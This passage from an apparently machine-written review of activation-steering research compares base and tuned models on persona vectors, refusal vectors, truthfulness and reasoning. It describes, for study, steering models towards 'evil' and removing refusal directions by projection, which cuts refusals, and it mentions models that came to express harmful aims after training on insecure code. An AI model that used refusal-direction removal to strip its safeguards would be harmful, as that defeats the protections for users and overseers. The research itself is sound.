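Like Heidari and colleagues, they scaled each vector to the average length of the steered model's activations and multiplied it by a steering strength c. With c = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation in whichever version of the model is being steered. They measured the effect as the average trait score with steering minus the score without it, on 20 neutral prompts with ten continuations each.

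### How early the vectors work

The first two checkpoints gave no usable vectors, because the model wrote incoherent text or failed to express the traits. At the third, after 12.6 billion tokens (reported as 0.22% of pretraining), steering raised scores for evil by 10 points, sycophancy by 12 and impoliteness by 17. At the 21-billion-token checkpoint, the unsteered model continued a sentence about Alex's business competitors with a remark about making products that nobody else could, while the model with the evil vector added wrote that Alex killed the competitors.

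The first humour vector appeared later, at 21 billion tokens, and humour's effect stayed below 9 points at every pretraining checkpoint. The other traits may have formed even earlier than 0.22% of the way through pretraining, since the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text about them.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried random vectors of the same length, and vectors made from the same texts with shuffled labels, at five checkpoints. Both had effects near zero, so the early vectors capture something specific to the traits.

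The vectors still changed a good deal afterwards. The cosine similarity between a trait's earliest vector and its final pretraining vector was only about 0.3. That is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but most of the early vector still points in other directions. Evil vectors made from the same final checkpoint with different kinds of prompt also had similarities below 0.5. The texts used to make the evil vectors changed too, with harm done for pleasure becoming more common early in pretraining.

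### Early vectors in the finished instruct model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also added the pretraining vectors to the final instruct model, using its chat template. The table shows the effect in points for selected checkpoints.

| Tokens seen when the vector was made | Evil | Sycophancy | Impoliteness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion | 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.8 | no vector |
| 210 billion | 5.2 | 9.0 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
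| 1.25 trillion | 1.0 | 9.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| 2.97 trillion | 4.8 | 11.1 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| 6.08 trillion (end) | 11.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 1.2 |

The paper's summary reports that the vectors form within 0.22% of pretraining and remain effective in the instruct model. Sycophancy is the only trait for which a vector formed that early also works in the instruct model. The earliest evil vector moved the instruct model's score by 0.09 points out of 100. The first impoliteness vector with a significant effect on the instruct model came from the checkpoint at 2.97 trillion tokens. The previous checkpoint was at 1.25 trillion, so an impoliteness direction that survives tuning appeared between 21% and 49% of the way through pretraining.

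The broader conclusion is sound, because vectors from the end of pretraining significantly changed all four traits in the instruct model. Tuning therefore did not create these directions from nothing. The early vectors serve as a control, since they were just as long but hardly affected evil or impoliteness.

### The effect after each training stage

The experimenters steered the versions of Olmo-3-7B after SFT, DPO and RLVR, using a vector made from each version in one test and the vector from the end of pretraining in another.

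| Trait | Source of the vector | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Same version | 16.5 | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Evil | Base | 16.5 | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Sycophancy | Same version | 16.2 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| Sycophancy | Base | 16.2 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Impoliteness | Same version | 38.1 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| Impoliteness | Base | – | 20.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
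| Humour | Same version | 5.3 | 23.3 | 11.0 | 8.6 |
| Humour | Base | 5.3 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

When each version of the model was steered with vectors taken from that same version, the effects on evil and sycophancy rose sharply after SFT, fell by about 15 points each at DPO, and changed less at RLVR. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that training suppresses these traits mainly at DPO, where the model first learns from preferences against harmful answers. The effect fell at DPO in seven of the eight rows, which supports their conclusion better than any single number does.

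But DPO mostly undid the rise from SFT. The final model still responded to its own vectors for evil, sycophancy and humour 3 to 4 points more than the base model did. Unlike the model's own sycophancy vector, the base model's declined mostly at SFT, before any preference training.

These results also show that later training does not make a model more responsive to every vector, even though the effect of steering grew at each stage of another branch of Olmo-3 in the evaluation-awareness study by Heidari and colleagues. Whether a model becomes more or less responsive may depend on whether the training encourages the steered behaviour.

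### Easier extraction or a changed model?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the rise after SFT to easier vector extraction. An SFT model can act out a trait on request, so its examples should be cleaner and the resulting vector more accurate. This explanation is reasonable when the vector comes from the SFT model.

They give the same explanation for the rise in evil when the vector comes from the base model, but it cannot be right in that case because the same vector is used in both models. Its effect rose from 16.5 points in the base model to 24.0 after SFT, so either the SFT model responds more strongly to it or something else about the test changed.

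The two kinds of test split the total rise for each trait into two parts. The first is the change from moving the base model's vector into the SFT model, and the second is the further change from replacing it with the SFT model's own vector.

| Trait | Total rise after SFT | From changing the model | From changing the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 15.9 | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| Sycophancy | 25.3 | −6.4 | 31.7 |
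| Humour | 18.0 | 1.2 | 16.9 |

A better vector accounts for nearly all of the rise in humour and more than all of the rise in sycophancy, as the extraction explanation predicts, but for only about half of the rise in evil.

The other half is not firm evidence that SFT made the model easier to steer. The experimenters steered the SFT model towards evil with c = 0.55, compared with 0.5 for the base model, and used the chat template only for the tuned versions. The results are also noisy. Evil vectors from the last four checkpoints raised the SFT model's score by 12 to 32 points, so a difference of 7.6 is modest.

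The advantage of the SFT model's own vectors also has two possible explanations. They may be better estimates of a direction that the base model already had, or tuning may have moved the direction. Adding the SFT model's sycophancy vector to the base model would help to distinguish these explanations. If it raised the base model's sycophancy by about 40 points, the base model must already have had the direction, and the Alex prompts must have estimated it poorly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues do not report this test.

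The split excludes impoliteness because the experimenters used a different layer and strength when they moved its vector between models. The impoliteness results still cast doubt on their claim that SFT suppresses impoliteness because the example answers are polite. In the SFT model, its own vector added only 2.5 points, but the base model's vector added 20 at a later layer and a higher strength. The SFT model could still become rude, so the weak result from its own vector may reflect a poor vector or an unsuitable layer.

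### A partial replication

Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data, gave broadly similar results. Its earliest public checkpoint is from 210 billion tokens (1.4%) into pretraining, too late to confirm the 0.22% figure. Vectors from that checkpoint raised evil by 11 points and impoliteness by 23. The 9-point rise in sycophancy was just short of statistical significance.

In the Apertus instruct model, vectors from the end of pretraining raised sycophancy by 30 points and impoliteness by 29, but evil by only 4.5. The first two effects are larger than in the base model, but the experimenters also steered the instruct model much harder, with c at 0.5 instead of 0.2 for sycophancy and 0.7 instead of 0.15 for impoliteness, so the comparison doesn't show that it is easier to steer. Apertus also has only one tuned version, so it can't be used to test the claim about DPO.

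The Apertus results also suggest how large the noise can be. The paper reports both 11.6 and 26.3 points for what appears to be the same test, with the final sycophancy vector applied to the final base model at the same layer and strength. If the tests were the same, repeating one can shift the result by as much as DPO lowered evil and sycophancy in Olmo-3.

### The Assistant Axis in base models

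Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *The Assistant Axis*. They made a vector for the helpful AI assistant, the character that tuning is meant to produce, and added it to models without that tuning.

The Assistant Axis is a vector computed from the activations of instruct models as they played 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and answered the same 240 questions in each. It is the average activation when the model answers as itself minus the average over the roles it fully adopted. Steering instruct models away from the assistant end of the axis makes them more likely to take on another identity. In one example, Qwen 3 32B was prompted to act as a debugger and then asked its name. It answered "Qwen" without steering, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

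Lu and colleagues then steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the axis from the instruct versions. They prefilled openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They generated 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength, and a judge sorted them into categories.

Steering towards the assistant end produced more people in supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a spiritual or religious purpose. The self-descriptions also became friendlier and kinder. Lu and colleagues infer that the axis draws mainly on helpful human characters from pretraining, and that tuning later adds other associations, such as being an AI.

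This kind of reverse test, which the Olmo-3 study lacks, shows that a vector from a tuned model can have a related meaning in the base model. It gives little idea of how strong the relationship is. Lu and colleagues chose the categories after summarising the completions and showed only some of those that shifted. They report no results for random vectors in the base models, so some of the shifts might come from adding any vector of the same size.

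They also compared the two Gemma models' activations for each role and found cosine similarities above 0.99. This result is limited in two ways. First, both models processed the same text, written by the instruct model, so the test shows that they represent a performance similarly, but not whether the base model would produce that performance itself. Second, the role vectors are plain averages that share a large common part, which can hide differences between them. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, although they differ from their mean in opposite directions.

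The principal components are better evidence because Lu and colleagues subtracted the mean over all roles before computing them. The top three had similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 between the base and instruct models. The main ways characters differ therefore changed little with tuning, at least when both models read the same text.

### Tuning as selection among characters

Both studies fit a broader account of what tuning does. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to simulate many characters by predicting text, including real people, fictional people and machines, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They describe the idea as bringing together earlier work by others.

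The forum version of the essay, *the persona selection model*, describes this in terms of probability. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over possible Assistants, and each training example is evidence about which one is right. For example, a model might start with a 70% probability that the Assistant is polite and 30% that it is rude. A polite Assistant would give a certain courteous answer 80% of the time, and a rude Assistant would give it 20%. Training on that answer should cut the probability of the rude Assistant to about 10%, and a second such example to under 3%.

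On this account, tuning makes the rude character unlikely, but the model can still represent it. This would explain why an impoliteness vector from the end of pretraining still works in a model trained to be polite. The account does not predict how far a vector of a given length will move the output, so it is compatible with instruct models being either easier or harder to steer than their base models.

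Some of the strongest evidence that tuning selects a character learned in pretraining comes from training experiments rather than steering experiments. Models trained to write insecure code for users who didn't ask for it also began to express a wish to harm people. Nearly identical training did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly requested insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that writing insecure code unasked is evidence of a malicious character, while writing it on request is evidence of an obedient one.

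They also point out that sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, usually still work on a tuned model after being fitted to its base model. But they warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features created by tuning, so researchers may find mostly inherited ones, a streetlight effect. The same concern applies to the Olmo-3 transfer test, since a vector made from a base model can only reveal directions that the base model has.

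### What would count against this view

Marks and colleagues would count it as evidence against their account if assistants behaved extremely unlike any person or fictional character, but they allow many exceptions. When a model miscounts the letters in a word, for example, they attribute the mistake to limited ability, much as a character may say something false because the author doesn't know better. This is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute from odd behaviour alone. The account also allows new skills, such as the syntax for calling tools, as long as the model treats them as skills of the Assistant.

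In one experiment by Marks and colleagues, tuning changed what a model predicted even when it was not writing as the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user would pose a probability puzzle if a coin came up heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. They do not think this settles how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains.

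Steering could test this more directly. The selection view would be in doubt if many vectors controlled a trait in an instruct model but had no effect on its base model at any layer or strength, in a task the base model could perform. The sycophancy vector from the Olmo-3 SFT model is a good candidate for this test because it worked four times as well in that model as the base model's vector did.

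## What happens when a vector from one model is used in the other?

An instruct model may respond more strongly to steering than its base model because its own vector is better or because it responds more to any vector. The persona-vector study of Olmo-3 could only partly separate these explanations because it tested the base model's vectors in the tuned versions but not the reverse. Testing each model's vector in the other separates them better. A matched pair allows a direct swap because both models have the same layers and activation width. Tuning also starts from the base model's weights, so a vector may keep at least part of its meaning in the other model.

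A full swap takes four tests. The effect sizes below are invented and show what three explanations predict.

| Explanation | Base vector in base | Instruct vector in base | Base vector in instruct | Instruct vector in instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base model yields a poor vector | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| The base model responds weakly | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Tuning moved the direction | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

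Without a swap, an experimenter has only the results in the outer columns, where a weak effect could come from either a poor vector or an unresponsive model. Testing one vector in both models shows how responsive each model is, and testing both vectors in one model shows which vector suits it better. Cosine similarities, such as those Xu reported for the analogy vectors, can't replace these tests, because two vectors can have low similarity and still share the component that affects the output.

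### Judging whether statements are true

Truthfulness vectors transfer well from base to tuned models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models two true and two false statements with labels, then asked them to label a new statement, such as "The city of Paris is in China", TRUE or FALSE. They made a difference-in-means vector for truth from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. They added the vector to make the model accept false statements and subtracted it to make the model reject true ones.

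They measured the effect as a share of the largest possible change. Suppose the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE averages −0.6 on false statements, and steering raises it to 0.8. The change is 1.4 out of a possible 1.6, so the effect is 0.88. The table gives averages over the six sets.

| Receiving model | Its own vector | The base model's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.74 | 0.74 |
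| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B base | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B instruct | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The base model's vector steers the tuned models at least as well as their own vectors do. It also steers them slightly better than it steers the base model, so the tuned models' small lead seems to come from how they respond to a vector, not from having better vectors. Du and colleagues did not test the tuned models' vectors in the base model.

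The earlier transfer of vectors from base to chat in Llama 2 fits this result. The base model's vectors worked best in roughly the layers where the two models' vectors were unusually similar, which Panickssery and colleagues take as a sign that RLHF changed these layers less. But the chat model's own vectors also worked best there, so these layers may just be good for steering with any vector.

### Making a model refuse

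Refusal vectors transfer much less reliably. Du and colleagues made a difference-in-means vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They added it while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and counted the answers that began with a phrase such as "I can't". The table gives the percentage of refusals in the Llama-3.1-8B family.

| Source of the vector | In the base model | In the SFT model | In the instruct model |
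|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Base | 59 | 85 | 8 |
| SFT | – | 100 | 98 |
| Instruct | – | – | 100 |

The instruct model refuses every request when steered with its own vector, so the 8% reflects a poor match between the base vector and this model, not a general resistance to steering. With the base vector, the SFT model refuses more often than the base model does. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT makes a model especially prone to refuse and that DPO later reduces this tendency. Comparing their models can't test this idea, because the SFT model is not an earlier stage of Meta's instruct model. It was tuned separately from the same base, using the Tülu 3 recipe.

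The 98% result means that a vector from one developer's tuning works almost perfectly in another developer's model. The two tuning efforts may have separately produced similar refusal directions, or both may have strengthened a direction that the base model already had but that its own vector did not capture.

Du and colleagues added each vector at its natural length, so the base vector's weak effect could be partly due to a short length. But they also did the reverse, removing the direction by projection to reduce refusals, and vector length doesn't affect that operation. In Llama, removing the base model's direction had little effect on the instruct model, while removing the instruct model's own direction worked. The two directions must therefore differ, as their low cosine similarity also suggests.

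Du and colleagues got similar results when they added the vectors to two other instruct models. Gemma-2-9B refused 75% of harmless requests with its own vector and 9% with the base model's. The small Qwen-1.5-0.5B refused 68% with its own and 27% with the base model's. Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions transfer only to a limited extent from base to tuned models. Qwen is a partial exception, because in its chat version, removing the base model's direction worked nearly as well as removing the chat version's own.

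Vectors seem to transfer better from tuned models to base models than the other way around. Du and colleagues say that refusal vectors from tuned models work in base models, but they cite earlier work for this and did not test it. In that work, vectors from the chat versions of the same Gemma and Qwen models made the base versions refuse more often. The base versions also refused some harmful requests without steering, so some refusal behavior existed before tuning.

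For Gemma, the instruct vector works in both models, while the base vector works only in the base model. This could happen if, for example, the base model refuses when the first number in its activation rises and the instruct model refuses when the second number rises. An instruct vector of (1, 1) would then work in both models, but a base vector of (1, 0) would work only in the base model. The difference may also depend on steering strength, which the earlier experimenters tuned and Du and colleagues did not.

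### Following format instructions

If tuning gives a model a cleaner representation of instructions, the tuned model's vectors might steer the base model better than the base model's own vectors do. Stolfo and colleagues tested this with format instructions, such as writing in lowercase or in JSON. In Gemma 2 2B, the instruct model's vectors made the base model follow more instructions than its own vectors did, whether or not the prompt also stated the instruction. In Gemma 2 9B, the instruct model's vectors helped the base model, but no more than its own vectors did. A vector for brevity from the 9B instruct model also made the base model's answers shorter as the strength increased.

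The 2B result suggests that the base model can respond to the right direction, but that its own activations give a poor estimate of that direction. A small base model that isn't about to obey the instruction may represent it only weakly at the last token of the prompt, where Stolfo and colleagues read the activations. A larger base model may represent it better, which would explain the 9B result, but two pairs of models are too few to establish that size matters. One of the four tests is again missing, because Stolfo and colleagues did not put the base models' vectors into the instruct models.

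*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) later moved the same kind of vector between two models of different sizes, the instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Their activations differ in width, so the vectors first had to pass through a learned map from one space to the other. The transferred vectors sometimes matched the receiving model's own but never beat them. The researchers suspect that their map handled the last token of the prompt badly because they trained it on web text, which doesn't contain chat-template tokens. A matched pair avoids this problem because it needs no map.

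### Four-way tests on maths problems

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) ran all four tests in three matched pairs. They froze the model's weights, added a vector at every layer, and trained the vectors with reinforcement learning so that the model solved more maths problems, rather than computing them as differences in means. The table shows the gain in average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, in percentage points, calculated from their raw scores.

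| Pair | Base vectors in base | Instruct vectors in base | Base vectors in instruct | Instruct vectors in instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.2 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3 | 2.3 | 13.7 | 18.4 |

Each model does best with its own vectors, which were trained to fit it. Swapping vectors reduces the gain more in the base models. Base vectors used in the instruct models achieve 55% to 94% of the gain from those models' own vectors, while instruct vectors used in the base models achieve only 28% to 38%.

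A likely reason is that the base vectors have to change more of the model's behavior. The Qwen2.5-1.5B base model scored only 0.5% without steering, compared with 13.4% for its instruct version, so the base vectors probably had to produce basic behaviors such as starting a solution and giving a final answer in the required form. Vectors trained in the instruct model didn't need to produce those behaviors, so they would be less useful in the base model.

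In Llama, the instruct model gains more than the base model from either set of vectors, as we would expect if tuning had made it more responsive. In Qwen, the base model gains more than the instruct model from the base vectors. But the Qwen2.5-7B instruct model already scored 35.8% without steering, and even its own vectors raised that by only 3.1 points, so a small gain is weak evidence that it responds less to steering.

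The Llama result also depends on giving both models the same plain-text prompt. When Sinii and colleagues trained and tested the instruct model with special chat tokens instead, transfer disappeared in both directions. The base vectors changed the instruct model's score from 11.8% to 11.7%, and the instruct vectors left the base model's score at about 0.9%. When a vector fails to transfer, the cause may therefore be a change of prompt format rather than a difference between the models.

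Some effects of these vectors are also superficial. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mainly made the model begin its solution with "To". Adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's gain in maths scores. This experiment was separate from the swaps, but it shows that a vector can improve scores without adding mathematical skill.

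### Backtracking while reasoning

The clearest evidence that models differ in responsiveness comes from backtracking, when a model stops partway through a solution and tries another approach. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) compares the Llama-3.1-8B base model with a reasoning model made by supervised fine-tuning it on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

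Ward and colleagues ran both models on the same solutions, which the reasoning model had written. They averaged each model's activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before a backtracking step and subtracted the overall average. Using the same text avoids a common problem with base models, which may not produce the behaviour needed to make a vector. The two models' vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

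Both vectors made the reasoning model backtrack more, to a similar degree, and neither had any effect in the base model. This matches the second row of the invented table, where the effect depends on the receiving model and hardly at all on the vector. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning connected an existing direction to a new behaviour.

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", which could have missed backtracking that the base model expressed in other words. But the vectors do more than directly raise the probability of those words, since the base vector had no significant positive component along the output directions of "wait" and "but". Adding random noise also increased the reasoning model's use of "Wait", so the model may be prone to backtrack when disturbed, but their vector had a much larger effect. The result comes from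 one pair of models.

### Steering a base model with a reasoning model's timing

A base model that doesn't respond to a transferred vector might still respond to one trained for it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They trained the vectors in the base model instead of transferring them from the reasoning model, and used the reasoning model to determine when to apply them.

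They first used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they trained a vector to move the base model towards the reasoning model's next token at points where the two models' predictions differed. In the test, the base model wrote the solution. Where the predictions differed, the reasoning model's activation determined which vector to add, and a small network set the vector's strength.

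Venhoff and colleagues report that this closes an average of 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models for four reasoning models trained only with reinforcement learning. For models trained by SFT on a stronger model's solutions, they report 11%. However, the scores for the four SFT models average about 8%, and the average reaches 11% only if QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, is included.

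The comparison at 32 billion parameters is the most useful because the base model is the same. Qwen2.5-32B scored about 69% on school maths problems without steering. Its score rose to 95.5% when it was guided by the reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, but only to 78.4% when it was guided by the SFT model. The guiding models themselves scored 97.2% and 97.6%, respectively.

Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while SFT on another model's solutions teaches new ones. Their controls support the claim that the vectors matter. In two of the pairs trained with reinforcement learning, random vectors of the same length made the base model worse, and choosing the kind of step at random cut the recovered share from about 77% to 20–28%.

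An SFT model that imitates another model's writing may differ from its base in more places, leaving more for a handful of vectors to correct. This could also explain the contrast between the two training methods, since steering affected 12% to 24% of tokens with the SFT models but only 5% to 12% with the models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that better training of the vectors might recover more of the gap.

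The 76% shows that the base model can carry out much of the reasoning when another model picks the moments to intervene. It is not evidence that a fixed vector could make a base model reason equally well, because the reasoning model also supplies information throughout the solution. For the Llama pair that Ward and colleagues studied, this help closed almost none of the gap, with results between −5.5% and 1.2% on three sets of problems.

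### Why transfer depends on the behaviour

A vector seems to transfer only if the receiving model already connects its direction to the behaviour. In the truthfulness test, both models can judge the statements and learn from the labelled examples what to write, so either model can use a truth direction immediately. In the backtracking test, the base model has a similar direction, but its later layers don't turn it into backtracking.

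Some base models can refuse, and vectors from their chat versions can make them refuse more often, but refusal vectors from the base models often fail in the tuned models. Tuning may have given refusal an additional trigger that the base vector doesn't contain. Base vectors don't always fail when tuning targets the behaviour, though. Persona vectors from the Olmo-3 base model still worked in its instruct version, even for traits that its preference training discouraged.

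The direction in which transfer works better also varies. The maths vectors kept more of their effect when they moved from base to instruct, while the Gemma refusal vectors worked better from instruct to base. Du and colleagues found that factual knowledge also transferred better from base to instruct, though they copied whole activations between models instead of adding vectors. They took activations from a true statement in one model and inserted them while the other model processed a false one. Activations from the base model almost always made the tuned model treat the false statement as true, but the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones, which the base model can't use.

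## How much of the gap comes from prompt format and test design?

An instruct model can also seem easier to steer because its test suits it better. Experimenters usually prompt the instruct model with the chat template it was trained on, and the base model with plain text or an unfamiliar template. If a steering vector then has more effect in the instruct model, the cause could be the tuned weights, the format or both.

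### A two-by-two example

Suppose an experimenter steers both models of a matched pair in both formats and gets these invented gains in trait score.

| Model | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 6 |
| Instruct | 14 | 30 |

The gap is 20 points in the usual comparison, where the base model gets plain text and the instruct model gets its chat template. It falls to 4 points when both models get plain text.

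The gap of 20 points can't be split into 4 from tuning and 16 from the template, because the template's effect depends on the model. It raises the gain in the instruct model, which has learned to use it, but lowers the gain in the base model by 4 points, so the gap is 24 when both models use the template. Neither format is neutral, since the template is unfamiliar to the base model and plain text is unusual input for a chat model. The gap of 20 is the right figure for comparing the models in normal use. Judging whether tuning made the model itself easier to steer requires the gains of both models in both formats.

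The examples used to make the vector also have a format. With two models, two formats for making the vector and two for testing it, a complete experiment has eight combinations.

### Experiments that vary the model and the format

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran six base models and their tuned versions in both formats, though they did not measure steering gains. They asked multiple-choice questions, added a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", and measured caving, the share of correct answers that a model abandons for the hinted option.

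In chat format, tuning seemed to increase caving, or abandoning a correct answer, in four pairs of base and tuned models. In plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. The chat comparison was misleading because four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. A steering test in chat format could mislead in the same way, since a base model that barely answers has little behaviour for a vector to change.

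Gupta and colleagues also found ways to make a base model behave more like a tuned one in chat format. Putting eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question, formatted as chat, raised caving in the Llama-3.1-8B base model from 22% to 69% on questions where a tuned model caves. The same texts without chat roles did not increase the effect of the hint. Fine-tuning on about 200 general examples, none with a hint, raised caving to at least the level seen in a model trained on 939,000 examples. A base model therefore seems to need few examples to become familiar with the format, although one fine-tuned on 200 conversations is arguably no longer a base model.

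Gupta and colleagues got a similar effect with a single vector. They took the difference between the SFT and base models' activations at one layer and added it to the base model, which then caved on 87% of test prompts, compared with 78% for the SFT model. But without a hint, it answered only 40% of the questions correctly, against 79%.

Their checks also suggest that logit-based tests may not show what a base model would write. For five instruct models, the option with the highest logit matched the written answer on 94% to 100% of prompts, but the match was worse for base models in plain text.

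In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) steered disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have feelings" on both plain text and the template, but only in instruct models. Without steering, eight base models gave disclaimers in 12% of answers to questions about themselves. Their instruct versions did so in 36% of answers on plain text and 53% with the template. Of the 41-point difference, 24 points came with the change of model and 17 with the template.

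For three of the instruct models, Maczan made a difference-in-means vector from conversations in the template, then added it in both formats. The table shows the percentage of answers with a disclaimer before and after steering.

| Instruct model | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 → 50 | 40 → 70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 → 53 | 52 → 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52 → 75 | 75 → 90 |

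Steering raised the rate of disclaimers by an average of 22 points on plain text and 21 with the template, so the template did not add to the effect of steering as it does in the invented example. But with the template, more answers were already disclaimers before steering. Steering turned about half of the remaining answers into disclaimers, compared with just over a third on plain text. The test used only ten prompts, and a random vector lowered Qwen's rate by 25 points, so small differences mean little.

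Maczan also compared average activations at the middle layer. The instruct model on plain text was, on average, 38% of the way along the line from the base model to the instruct model with its template. Adding the template accounted for the other 62%. These averages reflect every difference between the conditions, including the text the models wrote. Even so, anyone comparing the geometry of a base model on plain text with that of an instruct model in its template could easily mistake an effect of format for an effect of tuning.

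Maczan's experiment did not include a base model with the chat template, a combination that can be hard to test. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), chat-formatted prompts made the Qwen3-1.7B base model write gibberish. The researchers compared the base model on plain prompts with the instruct model on chat-formatted prompts, and they acknowledge that this mixes the effect of tuning with that of the template. They suggest giving the base model worked examples in a matching format, but did not try it.

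No published experiment appears to steer a matched pair in all four combinations, so nobody can yet say how much of the gap comes from the format. Earlier results suggest that format doesn't explain the whole gap. When Sinii and colleagues gave both Llama models the same plain-text maths prompts, the instruct model still gained more from either model's vectors. In the tool-calling tests, the instruct models usually led even though every prompt already contained the start of the JSON answer. But the lead was small in the truthfulness tests, where four labelled statements showed both models what kind of answer to give.

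### Web text and instructions

The content of a prompt matters as well as its format. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compares layers by their nearest neighbours. Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 texts through each model and recorded the activation at the last token. For each text, they found the ten others with the most similar activations. If two layers share seven of those ten neighbours, the text scores 0.7. The similarity of the two layers is the average score over all texts.

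On web text, the base and instruct versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar activations at corresponding layers throughout the model. On prompts from an instruction-following test, the similarity was much lower in the later layers. Both models received the same set of prompts, which suggests that the divergence comes from the tuned weights and not just from a difference in test format.

The two models differ most on instructions, possibly because they are about to write different things, as with Guda's one-word questions. A steering test on web text might therefore show a smaller gap than one on instructions. Wolfram and Schein studied only one matched pair in this way and did not steer it.

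### Descriptions, dialogues and stories

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested how much the kind of prompt can change the result in a single model, the Olmo-3-7B base model, using vectors for evil. They used their usual descriptions of Alex, short dialogues that stop before Alex's reply, and stories that the model continues after reading a few examples. They made a vector from each kind of prompt and a fourth from all three combined, then tested every vector on every kind of prompt. The table gives the rise in the evil score, out of 100.

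| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |
| All three | 9.0 | 20.1 | 8.3 |

The test prompts mattered far more than the source of the vector. Averaged over the three tests, all the vectors produced gains of between 10 and 13 points, although they pointed in quite different directions. But each of the first three vectors had three to five times as much effect on dialogues as on stories, so the same base model seems easy or hard to steer depending on what it is asked to continue. The gap of about 15 to 20 points between dialogues and stories is also much larger than the gap of 3 to 5 points between the base model and the final instruct model in the main experiment on evil.

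Dialogues again showed the largest effect when the experimenters repeated the work with a different judge. But in Apertus-8B, descriptions showed the largest effect, so no kind of prompt is always the easiest to steer. Apertus also responded better when the vector and the test used the same kind of prompt, with an average score of 22 versus 14 when they differed. In Olmo-3, matching made no difference.

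Vectors from stories and vectors from descriptions had almost the same average effect on the trait, but average coherence was 72 out of 100 with stories and 56 with descriptions. A comparison of how coherent two models stay when steered could therefore depend on which prompts produced the vectors.

### Seven ways to prompt for a vector

Braun and colleagues kept the test prompts for Llama 2 7B Chat the same and changed only the prompts that produced the vector. These prompts could include an answer letter at the end, an instruction for or against the behaviour, and five worked examples. Using at least one of these gives seven combinations.

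Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, depending on the prompts. With 200 or more examples, repeated samples from one type of prompt gave nearly identical vectors, so sampling error doesn't explain the low values. Vectors from every prompt type still worked on average, and no type was clearly best. The share of inputs that moved the wrong way was also fairly similar across types, at 29% to 43%.

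This finding agrees with the Olmo-3 result that quite different vectors can have similar effects. If it also holds for base models, the exact wording of the contrast prompts is unlikely to explain a large gap. But Braun and colleagues tested only one chat model on multiple-choice questions. That model could probably follow the instructions in its prompts, and a base model might not be able to.

### Reading activations before or after the behaviour

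The choice of source made a much larger difference in free text. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) steered three instruct models towards topics, styles, refusal and nonsense. They always added the vectors in the same way, but varied the text and the tokens that the activations were read from. An output counted as a success only if it showed the behaviour and was readable. The table gives the average success rate.

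| Source text | Last token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without an answer | 48 | 33 |
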